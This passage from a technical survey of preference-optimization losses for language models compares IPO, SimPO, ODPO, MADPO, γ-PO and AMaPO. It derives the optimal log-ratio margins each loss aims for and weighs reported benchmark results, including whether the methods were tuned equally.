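Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this missing stopping point defeats the purpose of $\beta$. If every rater prefers the chosen trajectory, the Bradley–Terry model can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward difference. The best model then gives the rejected trajectory a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty, which should keep the model close to the reference model, has less and less effect as the raters approach agreement.

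The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any strong preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the logistic loss is smallest when the scaled gap equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first output. This gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, when 75% of raters prefer the first output, and infinite when all of them do.

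Small samples make the problem worse. If 80% of raters would prefer one output in a pair, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With a single verdict per pair, which is common, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected than DPO because it trains a separate reward model, which does not fit such data perfectly. Developers regularize the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect.

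Their remedy starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \Psi\left(P(y \succ y')\right) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $y$ comes from the model in training, $y'$ comes from the model that produced the data, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting $\Psi$ to the log-odds gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.33% increases $\Psi$ as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

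With this choice, the optimal log-ratio gap between two outputs is the difference between their average win probabilities, divided by $\beta$. A dataset contains verdicts rather than win probabilities, so IPO uses each verdict in both orders. Read in the order chosen–rejected, the verdict sets a target of $1/\beta$ for the gap $g$. In the reverse order it sets a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is

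$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(g - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + g^2\right] = \left(g - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so training moves the gap toward $1/(2\beta)$, halfway between the two targets. A larger $\beta$ now keeps the model closer to the reference model, even if the labels are unanimous.

When many raters judge the same pair, some disagree with the others, and each loss combines their verdicts differently. The next table gives the log-ratio gap that minimizes the average loss, with the same settings as before.

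| Raters who prefer the first output | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Anything from −5 to 5 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 | 5 or more |

IPO's optimal margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which grows with the preference probability $p$ but never exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. The hinge loss also has a finite optimal margin, but it is the same for a 75% majority as for a 99% majority.

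Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on very small problems. In one, the model was three adjustable numbers that set the probabilities of three outputs, and the data contained one verdict for each pair of outputs, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the top output at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO kept the probabilities spread out when $\beta$ was large. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but such a model can fit its data perfectly, and they did not stop its training early.

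IPO has mostly done worse than DPO on language models. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting from a "Base" version of each that they had fine-tuned themselves and an off-the-shelf "Instruct" version. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers, was lower for IPO in all four settings, for example 11.8% against 15.1% for Mistral-Base. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder questions, IPO was ahead in one of the four.

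*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) found the same order after tuning both methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. IPO scored 34.8% and DPO scored 38.0% after one pass through the data. An infinite optimum may matter little if training ends long before the model gets near it, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves list early stopping as a way to limit the problem.

### A constant margin with unanimous labels

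Developers can also keep the logistic loss and subtract a target margin $\gamma$ inside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z - \gamma)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(\gamma - z)$, which is negative at every finite gap. If all the labels agree, the loss therefore keeps falling as the gap widens, and no finite gap minimizes it, just as without the margin. The margin changes only the weight that each pair receives during training, whereas in the hinge loss it sets the gap at which the loss stops falling.

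| Scaled gap $z$ | Weight without margin | Weight with $\gamma = 1$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.5 times |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 2.0 times |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 2.7 times |

The worked pair with log-likelihoods of −45 and −60 has a scaled gap of 1.3, and a margin of 1 doubles its weight. Badly ranked pairs already have a weight near 1, so the margin barely affects them. For pairs with a wide gap, the increase approaches a factor of $e^\gamma$, which is about 2.7 for a margin of 1. A margin thus makes training less selective by shifting effort toward pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

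This reweighting widens the gap reached in a run of limited length, even though a constant margin does not move the optimum. In the simplified calculation above, the scaled gap after 103 units of time is 4.6 without a margin and 5.6 with a margin of 1. After long training, the difference between the two gaps is almost exactly $\gamma$.

### A constant margin with mixed labels

The optimum does move if raters disagree. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefer the first output to the second, and let $z$ be the first output's scaled lead. The margin always favours the labelled winner, so a verdict for the first output contributes $-\log\sigma(z-\gamma)$ to the loss and a verdict for the second contributes $-\log\sigma(-z-\gamma)$. The average loss is

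$$L(z) = -p\log\sigma(z-\gamma) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z-\gamma)$$

At the minimum, the pushes from the two kinds of verdict balance:

$$p\,\sigma(\gamma - z) = (1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma + z)$$

Write $t = e^z$ and let $k = p/(1-p)$ be the odds of the preference. Replacing $\sigma$ by its formula and clearing the fractions gives a quadratic equation:

$$t^2 - (k-1)\,e^{\gamma}\,t - k = 0$$

Without a margin, its positive solution is $t = k$, so the best scaled gap is $\log k$. If 75% of raters prefer the first output, $k$ is 3 and the best scaled gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. With a margin of 1, the equation becomes $t^2 - 2et - 3 = 0$, and its positive solution is $t = e + \sqrt{e^2+3}$, or about 5.94. The margin therefore raises the best scaled gap to $\log 5.94$, or about 1.78.

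| Raters who prefer the first output | Best scaled gap, $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.71 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

An even split among raters still produces a tie at any margin, because the opposing verdicts cancel out. A margin exaggerates every majority short of unanimity. For example, when 75% of raters prefer one output, training with a margin can produce a scaled gap of 1.78, which corresponds to a preference of 86% under the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

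The exaggeration happens because the formula gives the advantage to whichever output the raters rejected. Meng and colleagues compare $\gamma$ to the home advantage in statistical models of sport, but the home team is known before the match, whereas the rejected output is known only after the raters have chosen. With equal rewards and a margin of 1, the formula gives each output a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54% instead of 100%. The formula is therefore not a consistent model of how raters choose, though it is useful as a training loss.

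Most datasets have one verdict per pair, which is the case in the table's last row, but the other rows matter too because a language model cannot adjust each pair separately. If the model processes two pairs similarly and they have opposite labels, training has to produce a compromise between them, much as it would if raters disagreed about a single pair.

Label smoothing has the opposite effect to a margin, because it turns unanimous labels into mixed ones. The loss treats each verdict as having a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, prove that a logistic loss on reward differences is then minimized at a difference of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. They used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 for the part of their loss that trains the language model, which gives a finite target of 1.10, the same as for a 75% majority.

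### SimPO

SimPO is the best-known method with a constant margin. Meng and colleagues designed it around a mismatch in DPO, whose implicit reward compares the trained model with the reference model although only the trained model generates text. Among the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a chosen trajectory with a lower average log-likelihood per token than the rejected one. Their loss instead uses the average log-likelihood itself:

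$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a trajectory. Without the division by length, a long chosen trajectory can outscore a short rejected one only if training inflates the probabilities of long texts. The division also stops long trajectories from dominating the gradient.

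The loss uses no reference model, which reduced training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. DPO can save the same amount of memory if developers compute the reference likelihoods separately. The loss also has no term that limits drift, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit it.

Suppose the chosen trajectory has 50 tokens and a log-likelihood of −45, and the rejected one has 60 tokens and a log-likelihood of −60. The averages per token are −0.9 and −1.0. With $\beta$ = 2, the reward difference is 0.2, and the loss without a margin is 0.60. A margin of 1.6 raises the loss to 1.62 and the pair's weight from 0.45 to 0.80. The reward difference reaches the margin when the averages differ by $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.8. The geometric mean of the chosen trajectory's token probabilities is then 2.2 times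 that of the rejected one's.

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is thus easier to interpret than $\gamma$ alone, and it varied widely among the settings that Meng and colleagues used:

| Setting | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs from a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

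The search for the first four settings covered six values of $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6. Both Mistral values lie at an end of that range, so better values may lie outside it.

### How much the margin contributes

SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. To find out how much each part contributed, Meng and colleagues removed them one at a time from the two Mistral runs:

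| Length-controlled win rate | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

The margin added 4.7 points in one setting and 1.2 in the other. The smaller gain is within the noise, since the standard deviation of the Mistral-Instruct model's uncorrected win rate is 1.4 points. Length normalization had a much larger effect in both settings, and SimPO outperformed DPO even without a margin.

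Meng and colleagues also trained Mistral-Base with a range of margins and measured ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen trajectory has the higher reward. Accuracy rose with $\gamma$, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, so beyond some point a larger margin improved ranking accuracy but made the model's own answers worse.

Two other measurements help explain this. As the margin increased, the reward differences spread out and the average log-likelihood of the chosen trajectories fell. Ranking accuracy does not reflect this fall because it depends only on which trajectory in a pair scores higher. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between learning the true rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, but left this to future work. The calculation for mixed labels is consistent with their suspicion, since a large margin makes the model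 exaggerate weak preferences.

### Later tests

A margin that helps SimPO does not necessarily help DPO. When Meng and colleagues added a constant margin to DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct and report that performance declined steadily as the margin grew, but the individual scores are less clear. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled win rate hardly changed (41.9% to 41.7%) and the uncorrected rate fell from 42.3% to 39.9%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the length-controlled rate rose by 1.2 points and the uncorrected rate fell by 1.6. Together, these tests give no reason to add a constant margin to DPO.

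Both groups attribute this to the reference model, which already gives each pair its own margin in DPO. Zhao and colleagues also treat SimPO's $\gamma$ as a substitute for a reference model. They imagine a model that gives every chosen trajectory the same per-token advantage over the rejected one in its pair. Length-normalized DPO with this model as its reference is exactly SimPO.

They then blended the two, subtracting part of the real reference gap and part of the constant. Under GPT-4 Turbo, the blend raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalized DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%. Under Llama 3 70B, that win rate rose by only 0.5 points, and the win rate without length control fell by 0.9 points. Because the blend gives each pair a different margin, its gains are not evidence for a constant margin.

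SimPO's advantage over DPO reappeared in these tests. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 48.0% after one pass through the data, and DPO had 38.0%. After three passes and further tuning, the gap narrowed to 48.4% versus 43.7%, and the win rates without length control were almost equal, at 44.6% and 43.9%.

The learning rate can matter more than the margin. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes SimPO runs that trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. In one setting, every run over-optimized, meaning that the summaries got worse while the loss kept improving, and no choice of $\gamma$ prevented this. With a lower learning rate, SimPO performed much better, and a suitable margin then helped.

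Meng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity after users reported that the published Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics. At the learning rate used for the published model, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 53.7%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. With a learning rate less than half as large, the win rate rose only to 38.8%, but accuracy barely fell, to 77.9%. Gemma 2 9B, a newer model from Google, showed no such loss at any of the learning rates they tried.

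Tuning $\gamma$ is also difficult because its effect depends on $\beta$ and on the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that $\beta$ in SimPO implicitly filters the training pairs, while the effect of $\gamma$ depends on how the reward gaps are distributed in the dataset. The weight formula shows how such filtering can arise. If a pair's average log-likelihoods already differ by 1, its weight is 0.20 with $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 0.6, but 0.0009 with $\beta$ = 10 and $\gamma$ = 3 (the last row of the settings table), even though $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.3 in both cases. In the second case, the pair has almost dropped out of training. At a large $\beta$, the logistic loss therefore behaves much like a hinge loss, and training on a pair nearly stops soon after its gap passes the margin. *ξ-DPO* proposes replacing the reward difference with a ratio of the chosen and rejected rewards, which cancels $\beta$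 and keeps the margin within fixed bounds. Its loss then minimizes the distance between the gap and a target, as IPO's does.

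## Should the margin depend on how much better one output is?

A constant target margin, such as SimPO's, requires the same lead in every pair, whether the rejected answer is toxic or only slightly less clear than the chosen one. Developers can often tell how large the difference is, because reward models and classifiers score both outputs and annotators can report how strongly they prefer one. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses this information to give each pair its own target margin.

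### DPO with an offset

Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(z - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f(d)$$

Here $z$ is the scaled log-ratio gap, $d$ is the chosen trajectory's score minus the rejected one's, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary DPO.

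The derivation assumes that a judge's impression of each trajectory is its implicit reward plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so the chosen trajectory seems better by more than $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(z - \Delta)$. Setting $\Delta = 0$ gives the Bradley–Terry model, which only requires the chosen trajectory to seem better. ODPO instead maximizes the probability that it seems better by more than a positive $\Delta$.

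This is the probability of passing a threshold, which is not quite what an annotator reports by choosing "much better" from a list. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* makes this distinction and notes that an exact model of strength labels would also need boundaries between the categories. The offset is therefore reasonable to use in training, but the derivation does not show how large it should be.

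In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and used the logarithm for $f$. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a score gap of 0.2 gives an offset of −1.61. At the start of training, when $z$ is 0, the push on a pair with score gap $d$ is $\sigma(\log d) = d/(1+d)$. A gap of 0.01 gives a push of about 0.01 and a gap of 3 gives 0.75, whereas DPO gives every pair 0.5. The logarithmic offset therefore works largely by reducing the weight of near-ties.

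Amini and colleagues relate ODPO to softmax margin, an older technique that adds a penalty to each wrong answer so that worse mistakes count for more. These penalties are never negative, but ODPO's logarithmic offset often is, and the two losses match only when every offset is zero or above.

### What the ODPO experiments found

The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. The offset was therefore below −0.69 for two reviews with the same sentiment and between 0 and 0.69 for a positive and a negative review.

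Amini and colleagues trained both methods at many values of $\beta$ and plotted reward against KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, ODPO produced every run on the Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run beat on both measures. With 7,500 pairs, it produced 66% of them.

The second experiment tried to make GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO almost halved toxicity, whereas DPO barely reduced it. All of the front came from ODPO at both sizes, but only 57% of it did with 10,000 pairs, so ODPO's advantage may mainly be that it learns from less data. Both methods had the same range of $\beta$, so a poor choice of $\beta$ for DPO is unlikely to explain the difference.

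The evidence from summarization is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures and picked ODPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of cases. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% differs clearly from an even split.

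The choice of $f$ also mattered. On the film reviews, models with the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while models with the raw score difference as the offset needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Every offset tested still beat DPO overall.

### The reward difference as an exact target

An offset asks the model to lead by at least a certain amount. A different approach asks for exactly the right lead. At the RLHF optimum, the scaled log-ratio gap equals the reward difference, so if a reward model supplies that difference, ordinary regression can aim at it directly:

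$$\mathcal{L} = (z - d)^2$$

REBEL, introduced in 2024, uses a loss of this form and measures log-ratios against the model from the previous round of training. The reward-model distillation of Fisch and colleagues, from the same year, applies the same form of loss to offline pairs. Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimization for Nemotron-4 converts $z$ and a scaled $d$ into Bradley–Terry probabilities and penalizes the divergence between them. Like IPO, these losses have a finite target, but their target varies from pair to pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, reward gaps of 0.2 and 3 give targets of 2 and 30 for the log-ratio gap.

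ODPO's target is less obvious because the labels may already reflect the size of the reward difference. Suppose many raters judge one pair, their verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward gap $d$, and the offset is also $d$. A verdict against the higher-scoring trajectory then has an offset of $-d$. The average loss is smallest when $z - d$ equals the log-odds of the verdicts, which are also $d$, so the target is $z = 2d$ and the reward difference is counted twice. If the offset is $\alpha d$, the target is $(1+\alpha)d$, which DPO would reach with its $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$.

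In ODPO's film-review experiment, the classifier's scores determined the labels, so no labels conflicted and this equivalence does not apply. The equivalence matters more for human labels, because a comparison with DPO at a single $\beta$ could then make a change in the effective $\beta$ look like a benefit of using the scores.

### Larger targets for close pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues for nearly the opposite of ODPO. Rho considers close pairs the most informative and widely separated pairs a source of overfitting. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model to estimate $d$ for each pair. It then subtracts no margin, but multiplies the DPO loss by a weight:

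$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MADPO}} = -w(d)\log\sigma(z), \qquad w(d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma\left(c(|d|)\,d\right)}{\sigma(d)} & d > -\tau \\ 1 & d \le -\tau \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold $\tau$, equal to 1 at the threshold, and below 1 beyond it:

$$c(d) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(d-\tau)}}$$

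The constant $\lambda$ sets how abruptly the coefficient changes.

Weighting can change the target because verdicts for and against the better trajectory get different weights. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, a share $\sigma(d)$ of them favours the better trajectory. Multiplying by $w(d)$ turns this share into $\sigma(cd)$, and the opposing share becomes $\sigma(-cd)$. The loss therefore behaves as if the reward gap were $cd$ rather than $d$.

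For a pair with a single label, the change is modest. If $d$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 4, the weight is 1.25 when the label agrees with the reward model and 0.69 when it disagrees. MADPO thus learns more from close pairs partly by giving more weight to labels that agree with the reward model than to labels that contradict it.

Rho gives $cd$ as the target for every pair, but that formula is correct only for gaps below $\tau$. Above $\tau$, the weight for opposing verdicts is fixed at 1, and the target becomes $d + \log w(d)$. This is never more than $\log 2$, or 0.69, below $d$, so the method lowers the target for pairs with wide gaps much less than $cd$ suggests.

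### Two pairs under two rules

Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.2 and another has a gap of 3. For MADPO, the example uses $c_{\max} = 4$ and $\tau = 7$ from Rho's stress test, along with $c_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. It also includes a lower threshold of 2 for comparison. The push is calculated at $z = 0$, for a pair with one verdict favouring the higher-scoring trajectory. The target is the best $z$ when many verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model.

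| Rule | Push, gap 0.2 | Push, gap 3 | Target, gap 0.2 | Target, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| ODPO, raw offset | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 6.00 |
| ODPO, logarithmic offset | 0.17 | 0.75 | Undefined | Undefined |
| MADPO, $\tau = 2$ | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 2.93 |
| MADPO, $\tau = 7$ | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 10.96 |

The logarithmic offset has no target here because an opposing verdict makes the score gap negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. In the other rows, the wider pair always has the larger target, but the rules differ in how much they stretch or shrink the reward difference. ODPO pushes harder on the wide pair and MADPO on the close one.

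The threshold matters a lot. With $\tau = 7$, a reward gap of 3 still counts as close, although under the Bradley–Terry model 95% of raters would prefer the higher-reward output. MADPO multiplies the target for that pair by about 3.7, so it behaves much like DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

### How much MADPO's results depend on tuning

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the results on 1,000 held-out posts. Measured by net win rate, the share of wins minus the share of losses, MADPO led DPO by 31 to 35 points and IPO by 65 to 68 across sampling temperatures. It led β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of pairs, by only 2 to 11 points.

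Removing parts of the method showed that most of the gain came from the larger targets for close pairs. With only these larger targets, the trained model had a net win rate of 80% to 83% against the model before training, compared with 42% to 45% for DPO and 48% to 52% for dampening wide pairs alone. The full method beat the version without dampening by 5.2 points when the model always picked the most probable token, but the two were about equal when it sampled at random.

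Rho chose $\beta$ for each method from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but MADPO's effective range was wider. A coefficient near 4 has much the same effect on the target as dividing $\beta$ by 4, so MADPO could reach an effective $\beta$ of 0.0025, while DPO could not go below 0.01. In a separate test with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, MADPO's net win rate against the starting model rose from 39.0% with $c_{\max} = 2$ to 58.7% with $c_{\max} = 6$, the largest value tried. Stronger amplification helped, but DPO with a smaller $\beta$ might capture part of the same gain. Rho also acknowledges that one model family and one task cannot establish a general advantage.

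### Margins based on the model's own ranking

Two methods need no outside score once the pairs are labelled. Both measure a pair's difficulty by $m$, the difference between the two outputs' rewards under the model being trained, but they use it in opposite ways.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, regard a small $m$ as a sign that the label may be unreliable. Their method, γ-PO, gives such pairs a smaller margin and clearly ranked pairs a larger one. For a batch of $n$ pairs, it chooses the margins $\gamma_i$ to minimize

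$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \gamma_i = n\,p_i\,\gamma_0$$

The shares $p_i$ sum to one, so the average margin stays at $\gamma_0$. The distribution $p_0$ gives every pair an equal share, and a larger $\eta$ keeps the margins closer together. This KL term compares sets of margins and does not measure drift from the reference model.

Taking the derivative with respect to each share shows that, at the minimum, the following quantity is the same for every pair:

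$$\gamma_0\,\sigma(\gamma_i - m_i) + \eta\log\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_0}$$

The logistic function lies between 0 and 1, so the largest margin can exceed the smallest by at most a factor of $e^{\gamma_0/\eta}$. For Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues list a $\gamma$ of 0.4 and an $\eta$ of 10, which gives a factor of 1.04. The listed 0.4 may instead be the ratio $\gamma/\beta$, since SimPO used $\gamma = 3$ with the same $\beta$ of 10 on similar data, and the factor would then be 1.49. Under either reading, the margins for Llama are fairly close to constant.

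*AMaPO* treats a small or negative $m$ as an error that needs more correction. Using SimPO's length-normalized rewards, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of $m$ in each batch, then sets

$$u = \max\left(\frac{\mu - m}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad \gamma = \begin{cases} 0 & u = 0 \\ \beta e^{u} & u > 0 \end{cases}$$

When the batch mean $\mu$ is positive, this formula gives a zero margin only to pairs with $m$ above $\mu$, although the paper describes it as giving a zero margin to correctly ranked pairs. For example, if $\mu = 1$, $s = 2$ and $\beta = 3$, a pair with $m = 1.1$ has no margin, but a pair with $m = 0.9$ has a margin of 3.15 even though the model also ranks it correctly. A wrongly ranked pair with $m = -1$ has a margin of 8.15. If $\mu$ is negative, as it could be early in training, only pairs above the mean get a margin.

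Both methods improved on SimPO despite their opposite rules. The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two papers used different reward models to select training pairs, so only columns from the same paper are directly comparable.

| Starting model | SimPO in the γ-PO tests | γ-PO | SimPO in the AMaPO tests | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 55.4% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
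| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29.3% | 31.2% | 32.1% | 34.5% |

The gains are 1.1 to 2.4 points, and the standard error of a single uncorrected win rate in the γ-PO tests is about 1.4 to 1.5 points. γ-PO had larger gains elsewhere, including an increase from 31.5% to 37.3% on Arena-Hard with Llama 3. *AMaPO* reports its largest AlpacaEval gain, from 22.0% to 26.4%, for a Llama 3 Base model. These results don't show that one direction is right, and some of the benefit may come from other changes in the training settings.

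### Strength divided by uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* separates the strength of a preference from the reliability of judgements about a prompt. Annotators give each preference a strength $k$, where a higher number means a stronger preference. A small network also assigns each prompt a scale $q$ between 0.5 and 2, with larger values for prompts that produce noisier comparisons. The paper tests two expressions as the input to the logistic loss:

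$$\frac{z}{q} - \alpha k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z - \alpha k}{q}$$

If $\alpha k$ is 1 and $q$ is 2, the first expression becomes positive when $z$ exceeds 2, so an uncertain prompt needs a wider gap. The second becomes positive when $z$ exceeds 1, whatever the value of $q$, so uncertainty doesn't change the threshold but makes the loss less sensitive to departures from it.

Estimating $q$ is difficult because most training prompts have only one pair, and the paper proves that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's scale, even when its margin is known. The method therefore estimates $q$ from features shared by many prompts. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five auxiliary models, each on a different four of the groups. Log-ratio gaps are then computed with each model on the group it was not trained on, and the network learns $q$ from these gaps and the strength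 labels. The resulting scale may reflect annotator disagreement, but it may also reflect task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models.

The best-performing version uses the second expression and divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on the HelpSteer3 preference data, and a reward model as judge, it won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800. On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. This version adds strength margins, prompt scales and length normalization to DPO, so these comparisons alone do not show how much the margins contribute.

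### Do the rules conflict?

The methods disagree about two separate things, which measure of the gap to use and which pairs should receive more weight.

| Method | Measure of the gap | Pairs that gain weight or margin |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Outside scores | Widely separated pairs |
| MADPO | A separate reward model | Close pairs |
| γ-PO | The trained model's own rewards | Pairs it already ranks well |
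| AMaPO | The trained model's own rewards | Pairs it ranks badly |
| Uncertainty-normalized margins | Strength labels from annotators | Strong preferences |

ODPO and AMaPO can have the same effect on a pair. If one answer scores far higher but the model prefers the other, both methods push the model harder toward the higher-scoring answer. ODPO and MADPO conflict more directly because both use outside scores, and γ-PO and AMaPO conflict because both use the model's own scores.

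Whether close pairs should get more or less weight depends on why their reward gap is small. Two proofs may differ by one wrong step, which is a subtle but real difference that the model should learn, so more weight makes sense. Two dialogue answers may be about equally good, in which case the label is close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label favors the worse answer 45% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2, so such pairs should get less weight. A rule that works well on one dataset may therefore do harm on another.

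### What a wrong score does

In the regression losses, an error in the reward model moves the target directly. If the estimated reward difference is too high by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the target for the log-ratio gap is too high by 10. ODPO's raw offset shifts by $\alpha$ times the error. The logarithmic offset is most sensitive near ties, because raising the score gap from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the offset as much as raising it from 3 to 6.

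MADPO fixes the weight at 1 for pairs in which the rejected trajectory scores much higher than the chosen one. Without this safeguard, the weight would grow roughly as $e^{(1-c_{\min})|d|}$, reaching about 148 for $c_{\min} = 0.5$ and a score gap of $d = -10$. Rho tested the safeguard by reversing the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large reward gaps. The gradients stayed close to DPO's with the safeguard but became many times larger without it. The test measured the stability of training, not the quality of the summaries.

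Setting the margin from the model's own rewards avoids errors in an outside score, but those rewards don't show why the model ranks a pair badly. The label may be wrong, or the model may not yet have learned a correct preference, and $m$ is the same in both cases. γ-PO reduces the margin for both, while AMaPO increases it.

Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO on Mistral 7B after reversing some labels at random. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, γ-PO beat SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 points with 10% reversed and 1.6 points with 20% reversed. Its lead did not grow as the labels became noisier, although one would expect it to if the lead came mainly from handling bad labels.

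### Whether the gains survive equal tuning

The tuning in these comparisons was often unequal. Sun and colleagues tried four values of $\gamma$ for SimPO, all at least 0.3, but used 0.15 for γ-PO on Mistral. They also tuned γ-PO's $\eta$, which SimPO does not have. SimPO with a constant margin of 0.15 would have been the natural control, especially since γ-PO's margins on Mistral can differ by only a few per cent.

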